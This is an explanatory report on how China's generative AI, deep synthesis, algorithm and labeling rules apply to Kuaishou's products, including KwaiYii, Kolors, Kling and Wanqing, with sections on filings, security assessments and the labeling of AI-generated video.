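# Kuaishou's compliance with China's generative AI and deep synthesis rules

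## Which Chinese AI rules apply to which Kuaishou products

Kuaishou Technology (快手) is a Beijing company that runs a short-video and live-streaming app of the same name. Kuaishou (2026) reported an average of 412.3 million daily users in the second quarter of 2026. The company also develops the KwaiYii language models, the image model Kolors and the video generator Kling. China regulates such generative AI products mainly through rules on online services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家互联网信息办公室), the national internet regulator, drew up with other ministries. The rules can require a company to file its algorithms and models with the regulator, assess their safety, control what they produce and label the output. Kuaishou's duties differ by product because they depend on who receives the service and what part the company plays in delivering it.

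### The products and the companies behind them

KwaiYii reached the public first. TechNode reported that Kuaishou began testing a ChatGPT-like service for Android on 18 August 2023. The service ran on a KwaiYii model with 13 billion parameters, and the report names no operating company other than Kuaishou. In July 2024, 快手 (2024) also presented tools that use KwaiYii models to write video and live-stream scripts for advertisers.

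In the same month, Kuaishou released Kolors as an open model. People can download its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it on their own machines. Kuaishou's *MODEL LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2024) states that the law of mainland China governs the license.

Kling launched on 6 June 2024, and Kuaishou reported in its 2025 annual results that the 3.0 series followed in February 2026. Other firms' software calls the model through Kling's API. An undated agreement for the API's mainland customers names Beijing Kuaishou Technology Co., Ltd. (北京快手科技有限公司) as the operator (快手, *“可灵 AI”API 付费服务协议*). On 2 July 2026, Kuaishou told the Hong Kong stock exchange that a subsidiary, Beijing Kling, would hold the Kling assets and business after a restructuring (快手, *有關認購、授予回購權及採納附屬公司股份參與計劃的須予披露交易及關連交易*, 2026).

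Outside investors have since paid about 19.8 billion yuan into Beijing Kling. 李 (2026) reported on 31 October, in *198亿到账！AI视频最大单笔融资诞生*, that Lucky Labs, the holding company through which Kuaishou owns Beijing Kling, keeps 66.68% of the equity and 52.45% of the votes. So Kling stays in the Kuaishou group. It is less certain whether Beijing Kling already operates the service. The business outlet Yicai (第一财经, 2026) reports in *可灵AI“单挑”字节谷歌* that investors can demand their money back if steps of the restructuring miss their deadlines, which suggests that some of those steps could come after the investment closed.

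Wanqing (万擎) is a platform on which customers run, adapt and deploy large models, including models from third parties. Its operator is 北京溪流湖科技有限公司, which trades as StreamLake, according to StreamLake's *快手万擎大模型平台服务协议* (2025).

### Four sets of rules, 2022 to 2025

The CAC issued the algorithm recommendation rules with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) provides an English text. The rules apply to online services in mainland China that use algorithms to recommend, rank, filter or dispatch, or that use "generative or synthetic–type" algorithms. They mainly require services to let users switch off personalized recommendation, and require services with influence over public opinion to file their algorithms with the regulator.

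The CAC issued the Deep Synthesis Provisions with the industry and police ministries, and they took effect on 10 January 2023 (国家互联网信息办公室, *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022). "Deep synthesis" means using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. The provisions apply to anyone who uses such technology to provide an online information service in mainland China. A provider must label the output, review both inputs and results, and verify its users' identities before letting them publish.

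Seven bodies, including the CAC and the broadcasting regulator, issued the Interim Measures for generative AI (国家互联网信息办公室, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), which have been in force since 15 August 2023. The measures apply to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. They cover more of the development process than the older rules, making providers responsible for the lawful origin of their training data as well as for the output. KwaiYii's chatbot test began three days after the measures took effect.

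The Labeling Measures, dated 7 March 2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. The CAC, the industry and police ministries and the broadcasting regulator published them in *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). They apply only to online services already covered by the three older sets of rules. Services that generate content must label it, and platforms that distribute content must look for those labels and warn viewers.

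*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, describes a measure on AI companions, in force since July 2026, that excludes ordinary question-answering and so would probably not cover a chatbot like KwaiYii's. It also describes an April 2026 draft that would require a "digital human" notice on screen for as long as a virtual presenter appears. Kuaishou sells advertisers a tool for making such presenters, so the draft would matter to it if adopted.

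### Who counts as the public

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, also from Han Kun, note that the April 2023 draft lacked this exemption. In their reading, it eases the burden on developers during research and on firms that use generative AI internally. Kuaishou has internal tools of this kind. 李 (2026), in *快手调整AI组织架构，任命可灵CEO*, lists MyFlicker, a general productivity agent, and Data Agent, which analyzes data.

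Whether the Interim Measures cover a product depends on whether outsiders can use it, not on whether it is called a test. Kling at first admitted only applicants, and by late July 2024 more than 300,000 people had access, according to 快手 (2024). A trial of that size would be hard to describe as research or internal use, though the Measures do not specify how many testers count as the public.

The text does not settle whether Kuaishou would be a provider if it sold Kling API access to a film studio whose staff alone used it. Article 22 counts an organization as a provider even if it supplies generative AI only through an API. But the same article defines a provider as someone who offers a "generative AI service", and Article 2 defines that service as one for the mainland public. The case for counting Kuaishou as a provider is clearer if the studio builds a public app on Kling, because the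 public then receives the output.

The treatment of film work matters for Kling because it has many professional users. Under Article 2 of the Interim Measures, where the state has separate rules for using generative AI in news, film or art, those rules prevail. 段 and colleagues read this as a link to existing sector rules, while 解 and colleagues take it to mean that the Interim Measures do not apply to such activities at all. The first reading seems better, because the Measures give way only where a separate rule exists. A studio's use of Kling therefore does not by itself exempt Kling from the Interim Measures.

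Article 2 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions applies them to online information services in mainland China that use deep synthesis, whoever their customers are. A business-only service that falls outside the Interim Measures may therefore still have to label its output and file its algorithms.

### Public opinion and social mobilization

Three of the four sets of rules impose heavier duties on services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". These services must file their algorithms and carry out a security assessment, which means testing and documenting the service's risks and safeguards. None of the three defines the phrase, but a separate 2018 CAC regulation does. It covers short video, live streaming, mini programs and any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions.

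The Kuaishou app clearly meets that test, and Kling very probably does too. Kling runs partly as a mini program inside the Kuaishou app, and the privacy policy attached to its mainland API agreement describes functions for publishing, following and liking, so people can use it to reach an audience as well as to make clips. It is less clear whether a plain chatbot such as KwaiYii's meets the test, because nobody but the user sees the conversation. The catch-all is broad enough to include it, but does not have to be read that way.

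Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a generative service that meets the test to complete a security assessment and algorithm filing. In practice, according to 解 and colleagues, this means an assessment plus model filing, a separate procedure for listing the service itself, or a lighter registration available to applications that call a model already on file.

### Provider, technical supporter, user, platform

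Article 23 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions defines three roles. The provider offers the service, the technical supporter supplies technology for it, and the user makes or spreads content with it. The Labeling Measures add duties for platforms that distribute content. A company's roles depend on what it does, and it can hold several at once. If an advertising firm builds Kling into its own mainland app, the firm is a user of Kling and a provider to its customers, and Kuaishou is at least the app's technical supporter.

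In its platform agreement for Wanqing, StreamLake says it gives customers only technical support for the platform, and it denies being a provider of deep synthesis or generative AI or a technical supporter. This denial is hard to reconcile with the definitions, because supplying technical support for a deep synthesis service is almost word for word what makes a company a technical supporter. The agreement also has a section for minors and their guardians, so Wanqing is not limited to corporate developers. It defines "generated content" as what a model returns in response to the customer's input.

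StreamLake can reasonably argue that it is not the provider when a third party offers its own closed model through Wanqing and signs its own agreement with the customer, because that third party looks like the provider. With open-source models, there is no such third party, and StreamLake runs the model and charges for the computing power. StreamLake and its customers can divide responsibility by contract without changing the roles that the regulations define.

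It is similarly unclear how the rules apply to Kolors. Publishing a model's weights is not obviously a "service", and whoever runs the model for the public becomes the provider. But Article 15 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers and technical supporters to carry out a security assessment if they supply models that can generate faces or voices, and an image model such as Kolors can generate faces.

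The table applies these tests to each product. Its entries follow from the wording of the rules, not from decisions by the CAC.

| Product | Kuaishou's role | Rules triggered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| KwaiYii public chatbot | Provider | Algorithm rules, Deep Synthesis Provisions, Interim Measures; Labeling Measures for any service since September 2025 | Lawful training data, content control, labels; filing and assessment if it meets the public-opinion test |
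| Kolors weights | Possibly technical supporter | Deep Synthesis Provisions; Interim Measures doubtful | Security assessment for face generation; possibly algorithm filing |
| Kling, mainland site and app | Provider | All four | Algorithm and model filing, assessment, content control, explicit and implicit labels |
| Kling, mainland API | Technical supporter, and provider where the public receives the output | Deep Synthesis Provisions; the others depend on the customer's use | Filing; labels where Kuaishou acts as provider; customers carry duties of their own |
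| Kling, international site | Provider to users abroad | Interim Measures only if it serves the mainland public; the other three uncertain | None clearly established for users abroad |
| Wanqing | StreamLake denies any role; technical supporter on the wording | Deep Synthesis Provisions; Interim Measures disputed | Algorithm filing; provider duties for some models |
| Kuaishou app, feed and search | Recommendation service | Algorithm rules | Algorithm filing, assessment, a switch to turn off personalization |
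| Kuaishou app, uploaded videos | Distribution platform | Algorithm rules, Labeling Measures | Check uploads for AI labels, warn viewers, offer a labeling tool |
| MyFlicker, Data Agent | In-house user | Exempt from the Interim Measures | None under the Interim Measures |

### Maker and distributor of the same video

Kuaishou appears in the table both as a maker of AI content and as a platform that distributes it. If a user in China generates a clip of a talking face with Kling and posts it on the Kuaishou app, both sets of duties apply. Kling's operator must add an explicit label that viewers can see or hear and an implicit, machine-readable label in the file's metadata. When posting the clip, the user must declare that it is AI-generated. The app must then check the file, show a notice beside the video and add its own name or code to the metadata.

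Kuaishou has only the app's share of these duties if the clip comes from a rival's generator, and only the generator's share if a Kling user posts on a rival's app. The two businesses overlap substantially. Kuaishou reported in July 2024 that nearly 20,000 merchants had used its large models on the Kuaishou platform over the previous half-year.

The restructuring will split these duties between companies. Once Beijing Kling operates Kling, it will be responsible for the generator's duties, and the app's operator will be responsible for the platform's. The change will also require filing updates, because Article 24 of the algorithm recommendation rules gives a provider ten working days to update its filing when filed information, such as the provider's name, changes.

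### Kling outside the mainland

Users of Kling's international site deal with yet another company. The terms that Kling AI (2026) published on 21 April name Kling AI Pte. Ltd. and its affiliates, whereas the September 2024 API terms from Kling AI (2024) named Lohas Games Pte. Ltd. The Interim Measures apply based on a service's audience, regardless of the company's nationality or where its engineers work. They therefore don't cover a video that Kling makes for a customer in Los Angeles, even if the model came from Beijing.

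That covers most of Kling's revenue. 新立场 (2026), in *快手旗下“可灵”筹备IPO，最早于2027年赴港上市*, cites business documents obtained by National Business Daily showing an overseas share of nearly 80% in the first quarter of 2026, up from about 60% a year earlier. Revenue is a rough measure of usage, since a few large API customers account for much of it.

The exemption applies only while the international site keeps mainland users out. Kling's mainland service requires a phone number to satisfy Chinese real-name rules, whereas the international site accepts an e-mail address. The eligibility clause in the international terms sets a minimum age and excludes people under sanctions, but not residents of mainland China. A web address doesn't establish which public a site serves either, because the one Kuaishou gave for the English site in 2024 appears in the mainland API agreement as Kling's own.

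If people in the mainland can sign up for the international site, it may be serving the mainland public without meeting the Interim Measures. When a service from abroad does this, Article 20 directs the CAC to have other bodies take "technical measures" against it. 段 and colleagues expect this to mean blocking. They add that a mainland company that builds a foreign service into its own public product must itself comply with the Measures.

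The Deep Synthesis Provisions leave more doubt about the international site. They apply to whoever uses deep synthesis technology "within" China to provide an online information service. This could mean that the service must reach people in China, which would exclude the site. It could also mean only that the provider must run the technology in China, in which case the site could fall under the Provisions if Kuaishou generates its videos on mainland servers. The Labeling Measures would then apply too, because they cover any service that comes under the Provisions.

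## Filing algorithms and models, and the record for KwaiYii and Kling

Algorithm filing records a particular algorithm, while model filing puts a whole service through official tests. Apps built on a filed model can use a lighter process, called registration. Kuaishou's terms and privacy policy for Kling's mainland API customers contain only one filing number, which belongs to the image model Kolors.

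### Algorithm filing

Article 24 of the algorithm recommendation rules gives a provider ten working days after launching its service to file. An undated guide from the city of Guangzhou, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists four documents: a signed undertaking, a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment of the algorithm, and the text the company proposes to publish. The company first files itself as an entity. Once the CAC accepts that entry, the company can submit an algorithm and link it to a product or a technical service.

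*生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, by Han Kun lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023), describes the statement and the self-assessment as the most substantive parts of the filing because they cover the company's organization, internal rules and safeguards. The CAC's own check is lighter, since Article 25 requires it to accept and publish any complete filing within thirty working days. But 解 and 赵 say the wait in 2023 was usually two to three months because applicants often had to supply missing material.

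Anyone can then look up the algorithm's type, the responsible company, the filing number and a short description of how the algorithm works and what it is for. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, the legal scholar 刘 (2025) objects that companies largely decide for themselves what this description reveals, and that many entries therefore contain little information.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions extend the filing duty to technical supporters. The CAC publishes deep synthesis filings in batches. The first batch, in June 2023, contained 41 algorithms, and the nineteenth appeared on 30 October 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*.

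### Model filing and registration

Model filing starts at the CAC's provincial-level office, which for a Beijing company is the Beijing office. The Guangzhou guide describes the process in Guangdong. The company collects a form, assesses its own service and submits the results. The local office reviews the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company revises the documents or the model and tries again. If it passes, the file goes to the national CAC, which reviews the documents and technology again. The national office then either issues a filing number or makes the company start again.

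The filing for a model is much longer than the one for an algorithm. It includes the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labeling training data, the list of blocked keywords and the questions the company used to test the model. The company also supplies two kinds of test account, one with content filters and one without, so officials can see both what the model produces by itself and what a customer would receive.

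An applicant for registration needs no security assessment report and receives a "launch number" (上线编号) instead of a filing number. According to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), local offices keep these records.

The boundary between model filing and registration is sometimes unclear. Mercedes-Benz put its in-car assistant through national model filing even though the assistant uses Douyin's Skylark model, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

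One product can need several entries because the procedures cover different things. Kling's public site requires both an algorithm filing and a model filing, and its API requires Kuaishou to file another algorithm as a technical supporter. A customer that builds a public app on Kling may need its own algorithm filing and registration. Registration is the lighter route, and the customer can use it only if Kling's underlying model is already on file.

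Both registers have grown quickly. By the end of 2024, the CAC had 302 generative AI services on file, 238 of them added that year, and local offices had registered 105 apps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. Six months later, there were 439 services and 233 apps. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records that the CAC added 120 services in July 2026 and 124 in September. Beijing accounts for about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026).

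### What the security assessment tests

Assessments for model filing now follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which does not bind companies by itself, but its introduction says it supports filing and registration work. An English text is available as State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. It lists Beijing Kuaishou Technology as a drafting organization, so Kuaishou helped write the standard that its own models have to meet. Most of its large rivals also took part, and the list includes Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and about three dozen others.

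The first part concerns training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the provider may not collect from that source. It must repeat the check after collection, with the same limit. The provider must then filter everything it keeps, for instance with keyword lists, classification models or manual spot checks. It must also record where the data came from and get people's consent before training on their personal information.

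The second part concerns output. The standard lists 31 types of safety risk, and at least 90% of the sampled output must contain none of them. If officials or the company sample 1,000 answers, the model can pass with up to 100 failures. An answer with several risks counts as one failure, and serious and mild failures count equally.

With a sample of that size, a model that exceeds the limit can still pass by chance. If such a model produces risky content 11% of the time, 1,000 independent answers would contain 110 failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the model would pass roughly one test in six.

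The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. The 10% limit therefore applies to the model without its filters, which should remove some of the remaining failures before the output reaches customers. This is consistent with the Guangzhou guide, which requires a test account without filters.

The questions for such tests come from a safety question bank, which the standard defines as a collection of questions that can cause the model to produce risky output. The standard suggests that providers keep adding questions and test again whenever they update the model. Under the rule on refusals, the model must refuse requests that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and it must answer all others. On paper, therefore, a company cannot comply by making its model refuse every political question.

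These tests suit a chatbot such as KwaiYii's better than a video generator. The standard covers video in its definition of a generative service and in its rules on filtering training data, but "answering" a question is an awkward way to describe making a clip. A keyword list can screen a written prompt, but Kling also animates pictures that users upload, and a harmless prompt can accompany a harmful picture. A reviewer also has to watch the clip, because the problem may be in a few frames or in the sound. Kuaishou announced in July 2024 that Kling could make ten-second clips from text. A sample of 1,000 such clips would run for nearly two hours and 47 minutes.

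Companies may face other assessments besides model filing. 解 and 赵 point out that the 2018 regulation on services with public-opinion attributes requires its own security assessment, which companies in practice submit through a police platform, and that the industry ministry runs a third system for telecom businesses. In 2023, 解 and 赵 could not tell whether the authorities would merge the three systems.

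### Kuaishou's entries

In the section on algorithms, the privacy policy that Kuaishou attaches to Kling's API agreement lists a model named 可图, the Chinese name of Kolors, with the model filing number Beijing-KeTu-202404280003. According to the policy, the model is mainly used for Kling's AI content generation. The policy contains no filing number for a model called Kling (可灵) or for KwaiYii (快意), and no algorithm filing number for any product.

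| Product | Procedure | Filing entity | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolors (可图) | Model filing | Not stated; the policy names Beijing Kuaishou Technology as Kling's operator | Beijing-KeTu-202404280003 | Probably 28 April 2024, from the digits in the number |
| Kolors (可图) | Algorithm filing | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Kling (可灵) | Model filing | Not established | None under Kling's own name in the API policy | Not established |
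| Kling (可灵) | Algorithm filing | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| KwaiYii (快意) | Model filing | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| KwaiYii (快意) | Algorithm filing | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Kuaishou may have made the filings that are missing from the table. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, which gathered the CAC's records up to April 2025 into one spreadsheet, counts four entries for Kuaishou. If Kolors is one of them, there are three more, but the published count does not show which products or procedures they concern. The spreadsheet has one sheet for deep synthesis algorithms and another, with 505 records, for generative AI services. The second sheet appears to combine two procedures, filing and registration. At the end of March 2025 the CAC had 346 services on file, according to Xinhua's *346 generative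 AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and MLex's figures imply 159 registered apps at the same date, which makes exactly 505. A Kuaishou record on that sheet could therefore be a filed model or only a registered app.

The date of the Kolors filing is inferred from the format of its number. Other entries in Trivium's data, such as Beijing-MathGPT-20231016, also combine a place, model name and date. If the Kolors number follows the same format, the filing dates from 28 April 2024 and 0003 is a serial number. That is 39 days before Kling opened to applicants on 6 June 2024 and about ten weeks before the open release of Kolors.

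It is harder to explain why the policy for Kling, a video generator, cites the filing for Kolors, an image model. Kling also makes still images, so Kuaishou may have listed the model behind the images and left out the one behind the videos. Kuaishou may instead treat the Kolors filing as covering the whole Kling service, which is closer to the policy's wording. The policy is undated, so it may also be out of date. An entry for 可灵 on the CAC's list would show that Kling does not depend on the Kolors filing alone.

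Launch dates narrow the search for the missing entries. If Kling's service began when it opened to applicants, its operator had until about 21 June 2024 to submit an algorithm filing. The CAC published its seventh deep synthesis batch on 5 August 2024 and its eighth on 1 November, so a filing made on time would most likely appear in one of those two. The seventh contains 487 algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. KwaiYii's chatbot test began on 18 August 2023, which put its deadline at 1 September. The second batch came out that same day, so KwaiYii's filing is more likely to be in the third, published on 5 January 2024. As for model filings, the CAC had only 64 services on file by the end of 2023, so a KwaiYii filing from that year would be easy to find.

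A service can be approved well before it appears in a list. Digital Policy Alert notes that the CAC's notice of 17 March 2026 covered services filed in January and February, so a service approved in the first days of January would have appeared more than two months later. An outsider who compared the notice with a launch date could wrongly conclude that the company had launched before filing.

### How to check an entry

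Readers can look up algorithms in the CAC's public online filing system and models in its list of generative AI services. The April 2024 list gave each model's name, filing entity, territory and number, according to DataGuidance's *China*. Neither source shows how a model performed in its security assessment, and the companies do not have to publish those results.

Large companies often file through subsidiaries, so searching only for "Kuaishou" can miss records. Trivium China found that Alibaba's 66 records belong to its logistics, shopping, food delivery and other arms. A careful search for Kuaishou's filings would also use the Chinese model names 可灵, 可图 and 快意, and the names of Beijing Kuaishou Technology, StreamLake's operating company and Beijing Kling.

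The last step is to compare the register with the product. Beijing requires live generative AI apps and functions to identify the filed service they use, including the model's name and filing number, either prominently or on the product's detail page. Zhitong Finance (2025) reported the rule in a notice of 31 December 2025. The algorithm rules separately require filers to display their algorithm filing number and a link to the published entry.

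An outsider can check Kling by looking at the site's footer, the app's information page and the mini program inside the Kuaishou app, and comparing the model name, number and company with the register. The Kolors number is in the sixth section of a privacy policy, which is hardly prominent, so it would not satisfy the Beijing rule unless Kuaishou also displays it somewhere more visible.

### The move to Beijing Kling

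Kuaishou decided in 2026 to move the Kling business into Beijing Kling Technology, and the filings may need to change as a result. A filing names the provider, which changes only when Beijing Kling takes over running the service. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reports that the China Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund agreed to invest 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of the company. Gaining a new shareholder did not by itself make anything in a typical filing inaccurate.

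The ten-working-day deadline for updating an algorithm filing applies from that day. The new company would also need its own entity entry, because the CAC's system accepts algorithms only from approved entities. The rules for the model filing are less clear. The Interim Measures refer to the same procedures for changing and canceling a filing, but the Guangzhou guide describes no way to transfer a filed model from one company to another. Officials could amend the entity's name or ask Beijing Kling to file again.

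TechNode treats the spinout as complete by September 2026, but its report does not mention the filings, and no public statement shows that either company has updated them. A number in the format of the Kolors filing contains a place, a model name and a date, but no company name. It could therefore stay the same while the entity listed beside it changes, and an outsider who checks only the number could miss the change. It is also unclear which company should hold the Kolors filing. If Kling still depends on it, Beijing Kling would be running a service under a number that may belong to another company in the group.

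### Notice or license

A filing number shows that the regulator accepted an entry for a named model from a named company, but not that it tested every later version. Kling's 3.0 series came out in February 2026, almost two years after the date in the Kolors filing number, and the standard only suggests that providers repeat their safety tests after an update.

Chinese legal scholars disagree about the legal nature of algorithm filing. 刘 sorts their views into four groups. Some regard filing as a license, because a company cannot lawfully stay in the market without it. Others call it a confirmation, by which the state publicly recognizes the company's algorithm. A third group considers it only a notice to the authorities, who must accept it if the papers are complete, while the company remains responsible for whatever goes wrong. The fourth view, which 刘 shares, is that filing is a purely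 factual act that collects information to help the authorities supervise companies later, without changing anyone's rights.

刘 mainly argues that officials check the form of the papers, not their substance, and adds that a license would be a barrier to new technology. But 刘 also recommends strict review and firm approval before a service starts, which would make filing very much like a license.

For algorithm filing, the notice view and 刘's view both fit the rules well. A company can start its service first and file up to ten working days later, and the CAC has to accept complete paperwork. In model filing, by contrast, local officials test the service, national officials review it again, and a company that fails has to start over. After the Mercedes-Benz assistant passed, the Beijing municipal government described it as "approved for operation". Private companies also treat missing permission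 as a reason to keep a product off the market. 解 and 赵 recount that a leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023, telling developers that they lacked the licenses required to operate in China.

Model filing therefore works as a license in practice. The Kolors number is better evidence than an algorithm filing would be, because it implies that officials examined the model before issuing the number. For the same reason, it is more important to know whether they also examined Kling's video model.

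## Labeling AI-generated video in Kling and on the Kuaishou app

China has required labels on AI-generated video since January 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China's Deep Synthesis Provisions took effect, but it did not specify what the labels should look like until more than two years later. Article 16 requires providers to mark everything their services generate or edit, in a way that doesn't interfere with use, and to keep logs. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label on content that could confuse or mislead the public, such as imitated voices, generated or swapped faces and realistic immersive scenes. For other deep synthesis services, it only requires providers to offer a labeling function and tell users about it. Article 18 forbids anyone from using technical means to delete, alter or hide the marks.

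These articles required providers to put the conspicuous label in a "reasonable" position but did not specify its size, duration or wording. They also imposed no labeling duties on platforms where users post videos made with another company's generator.

The Labeling Measures and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, filled most of these gaps on 1 September 2025. The Measures set out who must label what, and the standard, the text of which is in the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), describes the labels. According to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, which translates the standard, mandatory standards have almost the authority of law.

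### The visible label

The explicit label on a video must be text that contains "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) or "AI", together with "生成" (generated) or "合成" (synthesized). It must appear at an edge or in a corner of the opening picture and stay for at least two seconds at normal playback speed. The text's height must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side. Providers may repeat the label in the middle or at the end of the video.

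A company logo does not meet these requirements. A watermark that says only "Kling AI" would fail at any size because it contains "AI" but no word for "generated" or "synthesized."

The two-second minimum applies to videos of any length, so it covers a fifth of a ten-second clip but only about 1% of a three-minute one. A viewer who skips the opening will miss the label. The Labeling Measures partly make up for this by also requiring a notice around the player. Kling can easily show that notice on its own site, but a downloaded file does not include it.

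The standard's label for audio is either a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". For video, it requires only a text label, even though many generated videos now have sound. Kling AI, for example, advertises video with native audio. If someone extracts the soundtrack from a clip, the audio will not include the visible label.

An appendix to the standard lists text-to-video and image-to-video services as typical cases for an explicit label. The list covers only services that could confuse or mislead the public, and the appendix is informative, so it does not bind providers by itself. A realistic clip of a person clearly needs an explicit label, but a provider could argue that an obvious cartoon does not, although its file would still need an implicit label.

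### The label in the file

The implicit label is a short string in a field of the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with the picture and sound. The field's name must contain "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. The table applies the standard's format to a Kling clip that a user later posts on Kuaishou. Its entries are based on the standard and the Labeling Measures, not on an inspection of a real Kling file.

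| Field | Contents | When Kling generates the clip | After posting on Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 = is AI-generated, 2 = may be, 3 = suspected | 1 | 1 |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generator's provider | Kling's operator | Unchanged |
| ProduceID | The provider's unique number for the content | Kling's number | Unchanged |
| ReservedCode1 | Security data from the provider | Optional | Unchanged |
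| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform | Same as ContentProducer | The Kuaishou app's operator |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the content | Same as ProduceID | The app's number |
| ReservedCode2 | Security data from the platform | Optional | Optional |

A file may contain only one such label, and the label can name only one platform. If someone downloads the clip from Kuaishou and posts it on Douyin, Douyin's name would presumably replace Kuaishou's. The label would still trace the clip to Kling, but it would not list every platform that had carried it.

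Metadata is easy to lose. A screen recording creates a new file without it, and many editing programs drop fields they don't recognize. The standard lets providers store a digital signature in ReservedCode1 that can reveal changes to the other fields, but removing the whole label removes the signature too. A digital watermark hidden in the picture could survive some of this editing, but the standard makes such watermarks optional.

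The national cybersecurity standards committee adopted a separate guide to metadata labels in video files on 28 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content*. The labeling duty took effect four days later. Companies had known the metadata fields since the standard was published in March, but they had little time to adapt to the video guidance.

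### What a platform must do with an upload

Article 6 of the Labeling Measures requires a platform to check each file's metadata for an implicit label. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform must place a conspicuous notice near it telling viewers that it *is* AI-generated. If the platform finds no implicit label but the uploader declares the content AI-generated, the notice must tell viewers that it *may be*. If there is neither an implicit label nor a declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of AI generation, it must describe the content as *suspected* to be AI-generated. These three wordings match the values 1, 2 and 3 in the metadata.

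In all three cases, the platform must also record the content's status, the platform's name or code, and a content number in the metadata. It must provide a labeling function, which uploaders must use, and remind uploaders that they have to declare AI-generated content.

When a user declares that a video is AI-generated, the platform only has to tell viewers that it "may be" AI-generated. This wording is oddly weak, since the person who made the video knows where it came from. It is possibly weak because the platform cannot verify the declaration, whereas metadata names a provider whose records the authorities can check.

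Detection is the least demanding part of the system. The Measures set no minimum accuracy for a platform's detector. A platform must warn of suspected AI content only once it has detected something, so a platform with a poor detector has fewer notices to add. A stricter detector will sometimes flag real videos as suspected AI content, and the Measures set no limit on such errors either.

### When a provider may leave out the visible label

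Article 9 of the Labeling Measures lets a provider supply a file without an explicit label at the user's request. The provider must first make the user's labeling duty and responsibility clear in the user agreement. It must then keep logs, including information on who received the file, for at least six months. The exception does not cover the implicit label, which must remain in the file's metadata.

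This could suit a film studio that doesn't want text over its opening shot, but Article 9 doesn't require the user to give a reason. It also doesn't mention fees, so a mainland provider could sell files without visible labels as part of a membership, provided that it obtained the user's agreement and kept the logs. Article 9 doesn't specify whether ticking a box at download counts as a request. Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions has no similar exception, so a provider that relies on Article 9 is assuming that the later measures can relax the earlier rule.

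Article 8 requires a provider to explain the method and style of its labels in its user agreement. Article 12 requires it to give the authorities material on its labels during algorithm filing and security assessment. App stores must check such material before they list a generative app. If the Kuaishou app counts as a distribution platform for mini programs such as Kling's, Kuaishou would also have to check Kling's labels.

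### Kling's watermark in China and abroad

Kling's international service sells watermark removal as a membership benefit. Kling AI's *Terms of Paid Service* (2026), dated 21 April, list "Watermark removal" among the benefits of membership. The terms name six membership grades, from Standard to Enterprise, and the benefits depend on the package. The service's website also advertises a "Watermark-free membership".

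The general terms of the same date seem to conflict with the paid terms. In clause 4.5 of Kling AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), users agree to show a Kling name or logo when they distribute output, unless they have written permission not to. If the output has no brand mark for "objective reasons", they must state prominently that Kling AI generated it, for instance in the title. The paid terms prevail in a conflict, so a member could treat the watermark benefit as permission to leave out the brand entirely. A member could also follow both documents by removing the logo from the picture and naming Kling in the title.

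Clause 4.5 seems to be more about branding than about telling viewers that a video is synthetic. A small logo would satisfy its first part but not GB 45438-2025. This difference may not matter for customers abroad, because it is doubtful that the Labeling Measures apply to them, but it does matter once a clip from the international site reaches the Kuaishou app. If a member has removed the watermark and the file lacks the Chinese metadata, the app must rely on the uploader's declaration or its own detector.

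Less is clear about the mainland service. In its API agreement, Kuaishou limits business customers to using the API in mainland China and reminds them of their own duty to label output, but this doesn't establish what labels ordinary users receive. The wording, size and position of the mainland watermark are unclear, as is whether members can pay to remove it. The international terms don't resolve these questions.

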